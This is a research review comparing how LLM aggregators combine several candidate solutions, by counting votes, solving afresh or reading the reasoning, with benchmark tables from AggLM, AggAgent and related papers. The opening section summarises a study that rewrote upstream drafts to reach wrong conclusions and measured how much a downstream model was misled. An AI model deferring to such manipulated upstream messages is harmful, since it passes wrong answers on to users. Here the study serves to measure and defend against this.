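In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied two models working in a chain. The first drafts an answer with its reasoning, and the second reads the draft alongside evidence of its own, such as retrieved passages, before giving the final answer. The researchers rewrote drafts to reach the opposite conclusion while keeping the citations and the step-by-step format. In all 11 combinations of receiving model and question-answering benchmark they tested, accuracy fell when they turned a right conclusion into a wrong one, and rose when they did the reverse.

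Those rewrites also changed part of the reasoning, since only 60% to 73% of the text overlapped with the original. In a narrower test, Gong and colleagues edited only the final answer line and the sentence stating the conclusion. The remaining steps still supported the original answer, a mismatch that a careful reader should notice. Even so, the edit had a statistically significant effect in four of nine combinations. The stated answer therefore has some influence by itself, and reasoning that supports it adds to that influence. Li and colleagues' results fit the same pattern.

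Gong and colleagues also tested three ways to reduce the harm from wrong drafts: a general warning, the draft's reasoning without its answer, and a note on where the error was. A note with the correct location worked best, and one with the wrong location had no effect. The correct location helped these models more than removing the wrong answer did, which suggests that finding the error was the hard part. Someone must already know the error to write such a note, so it is not a usable method, but it shows how much models could gain from better error detection.

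### A small model trained to combine solutions

The aggregators so far were general-purpose models following instructions. Qi, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning*, trained small models to aggregate and called the result the Sample Set Aggregator. The proposer, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, writes five solutions to each problem. A script puts the problem and the five full solutions, in random order, into one prompt. The aggregator, which has at most 3 billion parameters, reads this prompt and answers the problem.

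Qi and colleagues trained the aggregator by reinforcement learning on about 17,400 such prompts from GSM8K and MATH. Each reply earned a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.05 for a wrong answer in the required format, and 0 otherwise. The reward did not depend on how the aggregator reached its answer, so copying a right answer earned the same reward as deriving one.

The tests covered five mathematics sets: GSM8K, MATH, AIME 2024, the 2023 AMC (an easier competition from the same organizers as AIME) and a set of olympiad problems. Single attempts averaged 45.5%, a majority vote over five scored 49.7%, and pass@5 was 59.7%. The 3-billion-parameter aggregator scored 56.1%, closing almost two thirds of the gap between the vote and pass@5. An untrained 7-billion-parameter model that read the same solutions and was told to follow the consensus scored 43.8%, worse than the vote, so access to full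 solutions was not enough by itself.

It is hard to tell how the trained aggregator uses the solutions, because it stopped writing down its reasoning during training. The prompt asks for reasoning between two markers, but the replies quickly shrank until the aggregator often just repeated the placeholder "reasoning process here" from the instructions and then gave an answer. Qi and colleagues also trained a version to answer without any reasoning step, and it did nearly as well. It averaged 53.9% and the standard version averaged 55.2% when both were trained only on GSM8K.

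To test whether the aggregator could do more than copy answers, Qi and colleagues removed the last 10% of every solution, where the final answer normally appears. They gave the shortened solutions to the standard aggregator and to a second version that had extra supervised training on about 7,500 worked examples before its reinforcement learning. In these examples, GPT-4.1 Nano, which had the answer key, explained how to get from five candidate solutions to the right answer.

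| Problem set | Full solutions, standard aggregator | Last 10% cut, standard aggregator | Last 10% cut, extra supervised training | Majority vote on full answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 93.3% | 74.2% | 90.0% | 91.7% |
| MATH | 76.8% | 52.8% | 67.8% | 68.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 13.3% | 0.0% | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| AMC 2023 | 57.5% | 22.5% | 40.0% | 47.5% |
| Olympiad problems | 39.8% | 23.0% | 31.0% | 31.0% |
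| Average | 56.1% | 34.5% | 47.1% | 49.7% |

The standard aggregator lost 21.6 points and fell far below the majority vote, so most of its advantage depended on having the ends of the solutions. The second version averaged 54.8% on full solutions and lost only 7.7 points when they were cut, probably because it still writes out its reasoning and can finish an interrupted calculation. In one problem, which involves adding up a long series of differences between cubes, it continued from the cut solutions to the right answer, 3159, which appears in none of them.

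This is the best evidence from the experiment that an aggregator can get something from reasoning besides its final answer, but it has several weaknesses. The cut removes the last steps along with the answer, so the loss doesn't measure the value of the answer alone. Both versions had trained on complete solutions, so some of the loss may come from the unfamiliar format. Some answers may also have remained in earlier steps. The test doesn't include a fresh solve. No language model received the answers alone, so the majority vote is the only answers-only method in the comparison.

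When shown full solutions, the aggregator mostly copied one of their answers. Qi and colleagues sorted its replies by whether any of the five solutions had the right answer and whether the aggregator's answer matched one of the solutions' answers. The figures are percentages of all problems in each set.

| Problem set | Right answer available: copied it | Available: copied a wrong one | Available: wrote a new wrong one | None available: wrote the right one | None available: copied a wrong one | None available: wrote a new wrong one |
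| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 87.7 | 2.3 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| MATH | 75.6 | 6.6 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 9.4 | 3.6 |
| AMC 2023 | 52.5 | 12.5 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.3 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 23.3 | 50.0 |
| Olympiad problems | 34.9 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 27.6 | 24.6 |

Between 88% and 100% of the aggregator's right answers were copies of answers in the solutions it was shown. Qi and colleagues inspected the rest, which no solution seemed to contain, and found that most were in the solutions after all, in a format that their extraction program missed, so even these seldom count as synthesis.

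They conclude that the aggregator rarely misses a right answer when one is available. That is true on GSM8K, but the aggregator missed 30% of the available right answers on AMC 2023 and half on AIME, though these sets have only 40 and 30 problems. Two rows of the table also don't match other reported results. The MATH row adds up to an accuracy of 79.2%, which they report elsewhere as the score for 15 solutions, not five. The AIME row implies that a right answer was available on 27% of the problems, but pass@5 was 17%.

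### Verdicts with and without their reasons

Factual questions allow a different comparison, in which the aggregator sees judgments about each candidate answer with or without the reasons for them. *Joint Constraint Aggregation for Qualifier-Sensitive Retrieval-Augmented QA* (Hsia, Lipton and Singh, 2026) studies questions for which a web search finds several plausible answers and a detail in the question determines which is correct. For a question about the original Broadway production of *Wicked*, for example, the answer may be Kristin Chenoweth, but more of the pages mention Ariana Grande, who is in the film.

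Their method, Joint Constraint Aggregation, has three steps. A model first splits the question into separate requirements, such as the role and the production. It then uses the web pages to check each candidate against each requirement, giving a verdict (satisfied, violated or not stated) and a short rationale. Finally, the model reads these reports on all the candidates and chooses one. It doesn't see the web pages again in this step, so it relies on the reports and its own memory.

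Hsia and colleagues kept the reports the same and compared three versions of the last step. The first was a fixed tally that added a point for each satisfied requirement, subtracted one for each violated requirement and picked the candidate with the highest total. It received partial credit if the right candidate tied for first place. The second version gave Llama 4 Scout only the verdicts, and the third gave it the rationales as well. The questions came from AmbigQA (996), a version of AmbigQA with candidates taken from the web pages (548), and SituatedQA (474), where the right answer depends on the date.

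| Last step | AmbigQA | AmbigQA, extracted candidates | SituatedQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed tally of verdicts | 85.3% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| Model, verdicts only | 89.1% | 90.5% | 84.1% |
| Model, verdicts and rationales | 93.3% | 93.6% | 85.5% |

Replacing the tally with a model added 3.8 points on both versions of AmbigQA and about 9 on SituatedQA. Adding the rationales gained another 3 to 4 points on AmbigQA, about as much as the switch to a model. On SituatedQA the rationales added 1.3 points, which is not statistically significant, so most of the gain there came without them.

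Almost all of the improvement came from questions where the verdicts did not favor the right candidate. Where the right candidate tied for the highest total, the full method beat the tally by 32 to 36 points. Where a wrong candidate had the highest total, it usually beat the tally by 26 to 31 points. Where the verdicts favored the right candidate, the full method did slightly worse than the tally, by 0.5 to 3.2 points, because a model that can overrule a count will sometimes overrule a correct one.

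The result is only indirect evidence about proposers and their final answers. A verdict already condenses reasoning about a candidate, and carries much more information than another model's answer of "B". The model in the last step may also have recognized the right answer from memory, which the tally can't do. This would inflate the gain from verdicts but not the further gain from rationales, since the same model makes the choice in both cases.

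The whole method may also help less with models that reason at length before they answer. Hsia and colleagues compared it with ordinary step-by-step prompting on questions where the web pages mentioned a wrong candidate more often than the right one. With the standard version of Qwen3-30B, the method led by 7.1 to 20.6 points. With the reasoning version, it led by only 1.0 to 2.9 points, and none of these differences were statistically significant. Perhaps the reasoning version already makes the same checks before it answers.

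### Long records of agents at work

Some proposers are agents that may run dozens of web searches and read many pages before answering a question. The record of this work, called a trajectory, can fill up to 128,000 tokens (word fragments), and eight records of that length don't fit in one prompt. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Lee, Yen and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of giving this material to an aggregator.

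In solution aggregation, the prompt contains the final reply from each of the eight runs, which includes more than the answer alone. On the search benchmarks, Lee and colleagues use the response format of BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions. This format includes an explanation and a confidence score along with the exact answer. On the two research benchmarks, the reply is a long report. In summary aggregation, a model first condenses each trajectory into a report, and the aggregator is given the eight reports.

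The third method is AggAgent, in which the aggregator is an agent. It starts with the question and some statistics about each run, then uses tools to fetch the final replies, search a trajectory for keywords or read a chosen section of it in full. The trajectories include the private thinking, the searches and the text of the pages they returned. AggAgent can't search the web itself.

Lee and colleagues tested three open models, each as both proposer and aggregator. The cells give the scores for solutions, summaries and searchable trajectories, in that order.

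| Benchmark | GLM-4.7-Flash | Qwen3.5-122B | MiniMax-M2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BrowseComp | 53.3 / 55.3 / 56.0 | 61.3 / 62.0 / 62.7 | 70.7 / 70.0 / 71.3 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (fixed document collection) | 70.7 / 70.7 / 71.3 | 73.3 / 73.3 / 74.7 | 76.7 / 76.7 / 77.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 32.9 / 34.8 / 37.4 | 51.0 / 50.3 / 54.2 | 54.2 / 58.1 / 60.0 |
| DeepSearchQA (questions with several answers) | 46.0 / 47.3 / 49.3 | 62.7 / 64.0 / 66.0 | 62.0 / 61.3 / 65.3 |
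| HealthBench-Hard (medical advice) | 15.7 / 7.4 / 28.0 | 26.3 / 23.0 / 28.1 | 21.8 / 16.9 / 24.5 |
| ResearchRubrics (research reports) | 36.8 / 31.7 / 45.3 | 42.1 / 37.5 / 49.4 | 44.0 / 40.3 / 45.4 |
| Average | 42.6 / 41.2 / 47.9 | 52.8 / 51.7 / 55.8 | 54.9 / 53.9 / 57.3 |

AggAgent came first in every cell, but its lead over solution aggregation varies a lot. The lead is one to four questions out of 150 on the two BrowseComp sets, 3 to 6 points on Humanity's Last Exam, and 3.3 points with each model on DeepSearchQA. The largest gains, up to 12 points, are on the research benchmarks. Another language model scores the reports in those benchmarks against a list of criteria, so these gains may reflect fuller reports as well as more accurate ones.

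Summaries did no better than final replies overall. On the four search benchmarks, they scored between 0.7 points lower and 3.9 points higher. On the research benchmarks, they scored 3 to 8 points lower, which Lee and colleagues attribute to lost detail. Summarizing added 41% to the cost of the eight runs, compared with 5.7% for AggAgent and 3.7% for solution aggregation.

*Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) compares full reasoning with summaries more directly, using cases where Qwen3-8B had one answer partway through its reasoning and another at the end. Three other models read the reasoning behind both answers and chose between them. With complete traces from MMLU-Pro, they picked the later answer 91.8% of the time. They chose correctly in all the cases where only the later answer was right, but in only 26.7% of those where only the earlier one was. With summaries of equal length,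 they picked the later answer 61.7% of the time. They were then correct in 57.1% of the cases where only the earlier answer was right, but in only 69.2% of those where only the later one was, and overall accuracy dropped from 73.2% to 65.0%. As in Li and colleagues' experiment, changing the input mainly shifted which answer the models favored, and did not make them better at telling right from wrong. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only about 40 questions, so the drop in accuracy could easily be chance.

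AggAgent's advantage over solution aggregation could come from seeing more material or from working through it in many steps. To help separate these, Lee and colleagues searched the trajectories once and gave an ordinary aggregator the final replies, filling the rest of the prompt with the most relevant excerpts. With the best of three search methods, the average score changed by +1.9 points for GLM, −0.7 for Qwen and +1.4 for MiniMax, compared with the final replies alone. AggAgent's gains over the same baseline were 5.3, 3.1 and 2.4 points. So more text in the prompt did little by itself, and much of the benefit came from letting the aggregator follow up on disagreements and decide what to read next.

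Private thinking contributed even less. When Lee and colleagues hid it and left the rest of the trajectories available, AggAgent's average fell by 2.8 points with GLM, 1.3 with Qwen and almost nothing with MiniMax, and it still beat solution aggregation with all three. The gains came mainly from the evidence the runs had collected, such as passages from web pages, which an aggregator can check in a way that it can't check another model's recollection of a fact. This is encouraging for users of commercial proposers, whose raw thinking is not available, though it applies to tasks with outside evidence and not necessarily to mathematics.

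Lee and colleagues also examined questions that MiniMax's aggregator got wrong although at least one run had been right. A better search tool would have fixed few of these failures. On Humanity's Last Exam, the aggregator found the right evidence but misread or ignored it in 68% of the 19 cases, and it failed to find the evidence in only 11%. On DeepSearchQA, misreading accounted for 58% of the failures.

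Unlike the Sample Set Aggregator, AggAgent sometimes gave right answers that none of the runs had reached. With MiniMax as the aggregator and the weaker GLM as the proposer, it scored above pass@8 on BrowseComp-Plus, which no method that only selects among the runs' answers can do. Lee and colleagues describe cases in which it put together a right answer from runs that were all wrong. But MiniMax, as the stronger model, may have known some of the answers without the runs.

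### The measured differences

The table below shows how much the same aggregator's score changes, in percentage points, between two inputs. The changes can't be compared across rows because Li and colleagues include only pairs that disagree, Farmanfarmaian includes only wrong attempts, and the others use whole benchmarks.

| Study and aggregator | Change of input | Benchmark | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
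| Li and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | Peer's answer → full written solution | MedQA; ARC-Challenge; GPQA Diamond; GSM8K | +1.7; +6.6; +1.3; −3.3 (none significant) |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | The same | MedQA; GPQA Diamond | +3.3; −0.9 |
| Farmanfarmaian | Wrong solutions with answers → answers masked | Competition mathematics | −0.5 (not significant) |
| Qi and colleagues, standard aggregator | Full solutions → last 10% cut | Five mathematics sets | −21.6 |
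| Qi and colleagues, extra supervised training | The same | Five mathematics sets | −7.7 |
| Hsia and colleagues, Llama 4 Scout | Verdicts → verdicts with rationales | AmbigQA (two versions); SituatedQA | +3 to +4; +1.3 (not significant) |
| Lee and colleagues, GLM; Qwen; MiniMax | Final replies → replies with excerpts from trajectories | Average of six agent benchmarks | +1.9; −0.7; +1.4 |
| Lee and colleagues, GLM; Qwen; MiniMax | Final replies → searchable trajectories, read in many steps | Average of six agent benchmarks | +5.3; +3.1; +2.4 |

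## Whether the aggregator uses the reasoning or counts votes

An aggregator that receives full solutions could count the final answers, solve the problem again from scratch, or use the reasoning to judge the answers and build on them. Its overall accuracy is poor evidence of which it does.

An aggregator that matches the accuracy of a majority vote is not necessarily counting votes. In *Learning to Refine* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-7B aggregated four of its own solutions to each problem in five mathematics sets. Its average accuracy was 39.4%, the same as the majority vote's, but its score on individual sets ranged from 1.1 points below the vote's to 1.7 points above, so it probably did more than count votes.

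An aggregator can beat the majority vote without seeing any reasoning, so beating the vote does not prove that it uses the reasoning. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b the five leading answers from an 8-billion-parameter model, without any reasoning. On one group of contest problems, its choices were 4.9 points more accurate than the smaller model's vote, presumably because it could work on the problems itself. On another group, they were 1.1 points less accurate than the vote.

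### What each explanation predicts

| Test | If it counts votes | If it solves the problem again | If it uses the reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minority-correct questions | Close to 0% | Its usual accuracy alone on such questions | Higher than alone, if it judges well |
| Every proposer is wrong | 0% | Its usual accuracy alone on such questions | Higher than alone if it repairs mistakes, lower if they mislead it |
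| A correct majority | Never overturns it | Overturns it as often as it would fail alone | Overturns it when it misjudges the text |
| Remove the reasoning, keep the answers | No change | No change | Accuracy changes |
| Attach the reasoning to a different answer | Follows the stated answers | No change | The reasoning pulls it toward the original answer |

An aggregator might follow a large majority and solve the problem again whenever the answers are split. It could then beat both the vote and its own solo score without reading any reasoning. Experiments that change the reasoning and keep the answers fixed are the best protection against wrongly crediting the reasoning for such a gain. *When Debate Helps* (2026) describes the opposite approach, using pairs of correct and wrong rationales of equal length with every stated answer and option letter removed. An aggregator that only counts answers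 should treat the two rationales alike, because it would have none to count.

### Sorting questions by the number of right attempts

Farmanfarmaian built sets of four attempts by Qwen3-4B at AIME and HMMT problems from 2025, with a known number of correct attempts in each set. The same model then answered each problem after seeing the problem with the full solutions, the problem with only the final answers, or the problem alone.

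| Right attempts among the four | Majority vote | Fresh solve | Answers only | Full solutions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.0% | 27.7% | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| One | 15.6% | 43.0% | 53.9% | 67.2% |
| Two or more | 96.0% | 59.7% | 71.0% | 88.7% |

When exactly one attempt was right, the aggregator did much better than the vote. It also did 24 points better than solving the problem from scratch, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Neither counting votes nor solving the problem again explains the aggregator's score by itself.

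Seeing only the final answers raised the model's accuracy by 11 points over solving from scratch, perhaps because it could check its own result against the list. Seeing the full solutions added another 13 points, but the scoring may have inflated this gain. Farmanfarmaian graded the first answer to appear in each reply, and answers-only replies sometimes gave an intermediate value first. When a rerun graded the last answer instead, the gain from reasoning on sets with two or more correct attempts fell from 16.1 points to 0.8.

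On those sets, the aggregator scored 7 points below the vote, which suggests it sometimes overturned a correct majority. The difference is not significant, since the aggregator did worse on ten problems and better on four.

The sets in which every attempt was wrong show most clearly that the model was not just solving the problems again. It scored 15.5% on these sets, while fresh solves would have scored about 27.7%. Its replies averaged 1,700 tokens, compared with 8,300 for a fresh solve. On AIME, 84.5% of its wrong answers matched one of the four answers in the prompt, compared with 37.1% of the wrong answers from fresh solves.

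A further control replaced the four wrong solutions with solutions to other problems. Accuracy was 12.7%, compared with 17.3% for wrong solutions to the right problem and 29.1% when the model solved the problem from scratch in the same rerun. Of the 192 wrong answers, 104 matched the answer to one of the unrelated problems. Some of these matches may be coincidences or passing mentions, but following the reasoning should have revealed that it was about a different problem. This small model seems to have often taken an answer from the prompt with little checking.

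Training can make an aggregator do more than count votes. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 184,000 worked solutions and 184,000 examples of turning four attempts into a better solution, all written by stronger models. When only one of the four attempts was right, the trained model scored 60.2% and voting scored 18.8%. A model that gets a problem right once in four tries would probably succeed on a quarter to a third of fresh attempts, so the model is unlikely to have reached 60.2% just by solving the problems again.

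A smaller experiment in the same paper separates skill at aggregating from skill at solving. One copy of the model trained on 20,000 worked solutions, and another on 10,000 worked solutions and 10,000 aggregation examples. Working alone, they scored about the same on AIME 2024, at 38.3% and 37.5%. When each aggregated four of its own attempts, the first rose to 44.3% and the second to 51.5%. They would still have scored about the same if both were simply solving the problems again, so the second copy had learned to get more out of the attempts, though better counting of the final answers could account for some of that.

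### Training a model to overrule the majority

Zhao and colleagues designed their trained aggregator, AggLM, with questions in mind where the correct answer is in the minority. They trained it from Qwen3-1.7B. It receives eight solutions without the private thinking behind them. Its prompt contains a warning that "any, all, or none of these solutions are correct or complete", and instructions to review them, correct mistakes, fill gaps and combine useful ideas into a final solution. AggLM does its own private thinking before it replies.

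The training data came from about 40,000 mathematics problems. For each problem, Qwen3-1.7B wrote 128 solutions, which the researchers divided into 16 sets of eight. They called a set hard if its most frequent answer was wrong and easy otherwise. They kept every hard set and added half as many easy ones, which gave 446,220 sets. During training, the model wrote eight replies to each set. A reply scored 1 if its final answer was right and 0 otherwise, and the training algorithm (GRPO) made replies that scored above the average of the eight more likely.

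On AIME 2025, the aggregator did best when trained mostly on hard sets with some easy ones mixed in. Mixtures with 5% to 50% as many easy sets as hard ones gave 48.7% to 50.0%. Training on hard sets alone gave 46.1%, little better than the untrained model's 44.9%, and adding every easy set, 2.7 times as many as the hard ones, gave 46.7%. The majority is always wrong in hard sets, so a model trained only on them could learn to reject the majority automatically.

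| Problem set | One attempt | Majority vote over eight | Untrained aggregator | AggLM | Pass@8 | Share of the gap between vote and pass@8 that AggLM closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 50.9% | 67.9% | 63.6% | 70.7% | 76.5% | 32% |
| AIME 2025 | 35.7% | 45.9% | 44.9% | 50.0% | 61.4% | 27% |
| HMMT 2024 | 22.5% | 29.0% | 29.5% | 33.3% | 36.7% | 57% |
| HMMT 2025 | 22.8% | 26.7% | 27.9% | 32.1% | 44.3% | 30% |

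AggLM beat the vote on all four sets, so it did more than count answers. It also did more than solve the problems again. Zhao and colleagues trained another version to both solve and aggregate, and with the same weights it scored higher when aggregating. Its score rose from 38.9% alone to 49.4% as an aggregator on AIME 2025, and from 49.1% to 70.0% on AIME 2024.

On three of the four problem sets, AggLM with eight solutions beat a majority vote over sixteen. Even if AggLM added its own attempt to the count as a ninth vote, that would not be enough to explain this result.

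AggLM's gains over majority voting were largest when the most frequent answer had few votes. With a large majority, the two did about equally well. An aggregator that reads the reasoning would produce this pattern, since there is more to correct when the attempts disagree. But so would one that follows large majorities and solves the problem again when the vote is split.

AggLM's results with solutions by the larger Qwen3-8B are better evidence that it reads the solutions. It scored 60.7% on HMMT 2025, compared with 56.4% for the vote, and 53.0% on HMMT 2024, compared with 44.6%. The small model alone solves only about 23% of either set, and the larger model probably also gets most of those problems right. The small model is unlikely to have gained 8 points on HMMT 2024 by solving the problems again, because it would have to succeed repeatedly where the larger model's vote fails. However,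 8 points is only two or three problems out of 30. Part of the gain would also come from a weak baseline if the vote counted equivalent forms of the same answer as different answers.

In one of the two AggLM replies that Zhao and colleagues print, the problem is to count the amounts of money, out of 1,000, for which a simple method of making change uses the fewest coins. AggLM reviews one solution's count of 390 failures and adopts its answer, 610, over another solution's 950. It seems to have chosen by reading the solutions, although in the printed excerpt it never points out that the other solution counted 750 failures, which would give an answer of 250, not 950.

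The second reply reaches the right answer, 510, to a geometry problem that all eight solutions got wrong. Zhao and colleagues describe the reply as combining useful strategies from the solutions, but the excerpt looks more like a new solution. The aggregator calculates the area itself, notes that other solutions gave 15, 28 and 508, and keeps its own result.

### Weak solutions and a capable aggregator

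Zhao and colleagues also had Qwen3-1.7B aggregate solutions it had written with its private thinking turned off. These solutions were much worse than the ones it normally writes.

| Problem set | Aggregator alone, with thinking | Majority vote over weak solutions | Untrained aggregator | AggLM | Pass@8 of weak solutions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 50.9% | 18.1% | 28.5% | 30.0% | 32.8% |
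| AIME 2025 | 35.7% | 15.4% | 17.8% | 19.8% | 24.5% |
| HMMT 2024 | 22.5% | 8.8% | 16.3% | 17.0% | 16.1% |
| HMMT 2025 | 22.8% | 7.3% | 12.1% | 12.8% | 14.1% |

Both aggregators beat voting on every set, and the paper presents this as evidence that AggLM corrects and synthesizes solutions. On HMMT 2024, both scored above pass@8, the highest score possible from only selecting among the solutions. But the same model, working alone with thinking, would have beaten both aggregators on every set. On AIME 2024, reading the weak solutions seems to have lowered the untrained aggregator's score by 22 points.

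This comparison is fair only if the aggregator was thinking too. It probably was, since both replies printed in the AggLM paper contain private thinking. But the untrained aggregator thought much less than when it solved problems alone, averaging 2,800 tokens per reply on AIME 2024 instead of 10,200. Most likely, seeing the solutions led the model to stop early, as apparently happened in Farmanfarmaian's experiment.

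The aggregator's score fell between the vote's score and its own solo score, which fits a mixture of two behaviors. It relied on the attempts far more than it should have, but it sometimes found a right answer that the vote missed. Those extra right answers are weak evidence that it used the reasoning in the attempts, because a model that can solve half of the problems alone needs little help to improve on a vote that gets 18%.

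### Choosing an answer and writing a new one

An aggregator that only has to name the best attempt has less room to solve the problem again. *LLMs Can Generate a Better Answer by Aggregating Their Own Responses* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tests Generative Self-Aggregation, in which a model reads three of its own responses and writes a new one. The paper compares this with having the same model read three responses and return the number of the best one, and with taking a vote. The vote uses four responses so that each method takes four model calls.

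| Model and benchmark | One attempt | Vote over four | Choose one of three | Write a new response from three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 82.5% | 86.4% | 85.0% | 86.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 29.3% | 31.7% | 31.3% | 32.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, GPQA | 32.1% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, MMLU | 63.1% | 65.6% | 64.5% | 65.6% |
| GPT-4o mini, GSM8K | 93.5% | 94.8% | 94.5% | 94.7% |
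| GPT-4o mini, MATH | 76.5% | 77.3% | 76.8% | 78.3% |
| GPT-4o mini, GPQA | 41.1% | 40.4% | 38.4% | 42.2% |
| GPT-4o mini, MMLU | 80.9% | 85.0% | 80.5% | 85.1% |

Writing a solution beat choosing one in every row, by 0.2 to 4.6 points. Li and colleagues attribute this to models getting a lot of practice at producing text and little at judging it. Another possibility is that writing a solution gives the model space to work on the problem, whereas returning a number gives it almost none.

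Choosing did not beat the vote in any of these rows, though GPT-4o mini scored a point higher by choosing on SVAMP, another set of word problems. On MMLU, GPT-4o mini did slightly worse when choosing among three full responses than with a single attempt, while the vote gained 4 points, so the model was evidently not counting votes.

Writing also beat a single attempt in every row, so the earlier responses helped. But its score was always within 2 points of the vote's, and the experiment did not test an aggregator that saw only the final answers. Most of the benefit could therefore have come from seeing which answers were common.

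Li and colleagues illustrate their method with a word problem about wolves and cougars. Two of the three original responses are wrong, and the new response reaches the correct answer by a shorter route than the third. The model may have improved on the third response or solved an easy problem from scratch.

### Right answers when every proposer is wrong

*CoT-based Synthesizer*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, makes the strongest claim for synthesis, which is that its model can produce a right answer even when all of the candidate responses are flawed. The model reasons step by step about the candidates and combines complementary information from them.

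Wang and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter mathematics version of the Synthesizer on solutions from their own trained model. It averaged 69.6% on five problem sets, slightly below the 70.5% from voting. Their own model scored 73.6% when aggregating the same solutions. When all four solutions were wrong, their model was still right 5.9% of the time, while they report that every baseline, including the Synthesizer, failed. An exact zero would be surprising for the Synthesizer, since it writes its own solutions.

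Some of these successes may come from the model solving the problem from scratch. Wang and colleagues' model gets 64.3% of problems right in one attempt, so on a fifth try it would probably solve some of the problems it missed four times in a row.

Farmanfarmaian's comparison suggests that there may be little synthesis left. On 15 of the 30 HMMT problems, all 24 of the model's initial attempts were wrong. Aggregators given sets of four of these wrong attempts succeeded on 6 of 60 sets, and fresh solves succeeded on 4 of 60. Neither succeeded on any of the nine AIME problems where the initial attempts were also all wrong. On problems that the model could sometimes solve, the aggregator did much worse than a fresh solve.

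The aggregator can combine information from separate solutions when it is easy to find. In an artificial task, the right answer was the sum of two values, and each of two wrong solutions supplied one of the values. The aggregator got 76.7% of these problems right. It got none right when given only the problem or only the answers.

Repeated aggregation may do better than a single pass. Farmanfarmaian cites Recursive Self-Aggregation, a method by Venkatraman and colleagues (2025) in which the same 4-billion-parameter model aggregates small groups of attempts for ten rounds. It scored 73.2% on AIME 2025, compared with 68.3% for a vote with the same budget. In one example, the model had to add up the divisors of 9! that end in 1. It reached 1 + 21 + 81 = 103 by combining correct steps from several flawed attempts, none of which had followed the full route. This is how synthesis should work, but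 one example doesn't establish how often it happens.

Evidence from the strongest models is scarce. In *Beyond Self-Checking*, nine frontier models check one another's responses, and the system then assembles valid fragments of wrong responses into a solution. It scored 52.2% on 1,369 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, 7.4 points above the best single model. Selecting answers by confidence gave 4.5 of those points. Assembling the fragments contributed at most the remaining 2.9, and some of that could come from solving the questions again.

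### Corrections to unanimous answers

An aggregator that only counts votes keeps any answer that all proposers agree on. In the system described in *Beyond Consensus* (Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss, 2026), one model answers reworded versions of the same question, and an aggregator always reads the complete reasoning traces, even when the answers agree. The paper reports that this aggregator corrects some unanimous errors and that its helpful changes consistently outnumber its harmful ones, which it calls the aggregation paradox. It attributes the gain to the aggregator combining correct intermediate steps from reasoning chains that voting would discard.

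The abstract mentions no fresh-solve control, so it is worth asking what solving again would achieve. Suppose a model gets a question right with probability *p* and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. It makes *m* attempts and then a fresh one that ignores them. The chance that the fresh attempt corrects a unanimous error is

(1 − *p*)^*m* · *p*

and the chance that it spoils a unanimous right answer is

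*p*^*m* · (1 − *p*)

With more than one attempt, replacing every unanimous answer with a fresh one fixes more errors than it introduces only if *p* is below one half. It should therefore lower accuracy on a benchmark where the model usually does well.

This makes Fadnavis and colleagues' result more interesting than a few successful corrections would be. But the result could have explanations other than the aggregator reading the traces. The aggregator may have thought for longer than the proposers did, or solved the question again and departed from the consensus only when it was confident. The full set of traces could also help in the way Fadnavis and colleagues propose. The obvious way to test these explanations would be to have the same model solve only the unanimous questions from scratch, with the same thinking budget.

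Ma and Zhang measured how far solving again can correct a vote when a model ignores its earlier attempts. They call a change of the vote's answer a rescue if it replaces a wrong answer with the right one, and a regression if it does the reverse. With *R* rescues and *D* regressions among *N* cases, accuracy changes by

(*R* − *D*)/*N*

Three open models each answered 150 competition problems 16 times. The vote scored 78.4%. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was among the 16 attempts in only 43% of cases. Each model then made eight new attempts, and if at least five agreed on a different answer, that answer replaced the vote's. This happened in 1% of cases and raised accuracy by 0.7 points. When the vote was wrong, the new attempts failed to agree 60% of the time and repeated the wrong answer 31% of the time.

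The same rule worked better when the models wrote code for the same problems and a computer ran it, producing 2.8 rescues and 0.7 regressions per 100 cases. Requiring six programs to agree reduced rescues to 2.6 and eliminated regressions. To correct many firm majorities, an aggregator probably needs information beyond more reasoning by the same model.

In medicine, the reasoning behind a unanimous answer may contain little information about whether the answer is right. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examines questions on which eight attempts agree. On MedQA, 13.4% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Given one right and one wrong consensus, a measure of how much the eight rationales differ in meaning identified the right one 58.7% of the time, where chance is 50%. An instruction to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 unanimous answers.

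Retrieved documents that argued against the consensus worked better, changing 14% to 27% of wrong answers and 3% to 6% of right ones across three benchmarks. Accuracy could still fall, because right answers are far more common. If those rates applied to 100 unanimous MedQA answers, the documents would change 2 to 4 wrong answers and 3 to 5 right ones.

### Different reasoning for the same answers

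*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) most directly tests whether a model uses its peers' reasoning or only counts their votes. The experiment kept the peers' answers fixed and varied how much the model saw of messages that disagreed with it. The model saw the full message, only the final-answer line, everything except that line, or no message. Measured against no message, the reasoning accounted for 69% of the peers' influence, with an interval of 67% to 72%. If the model only counted votes, that share would be close to zero.

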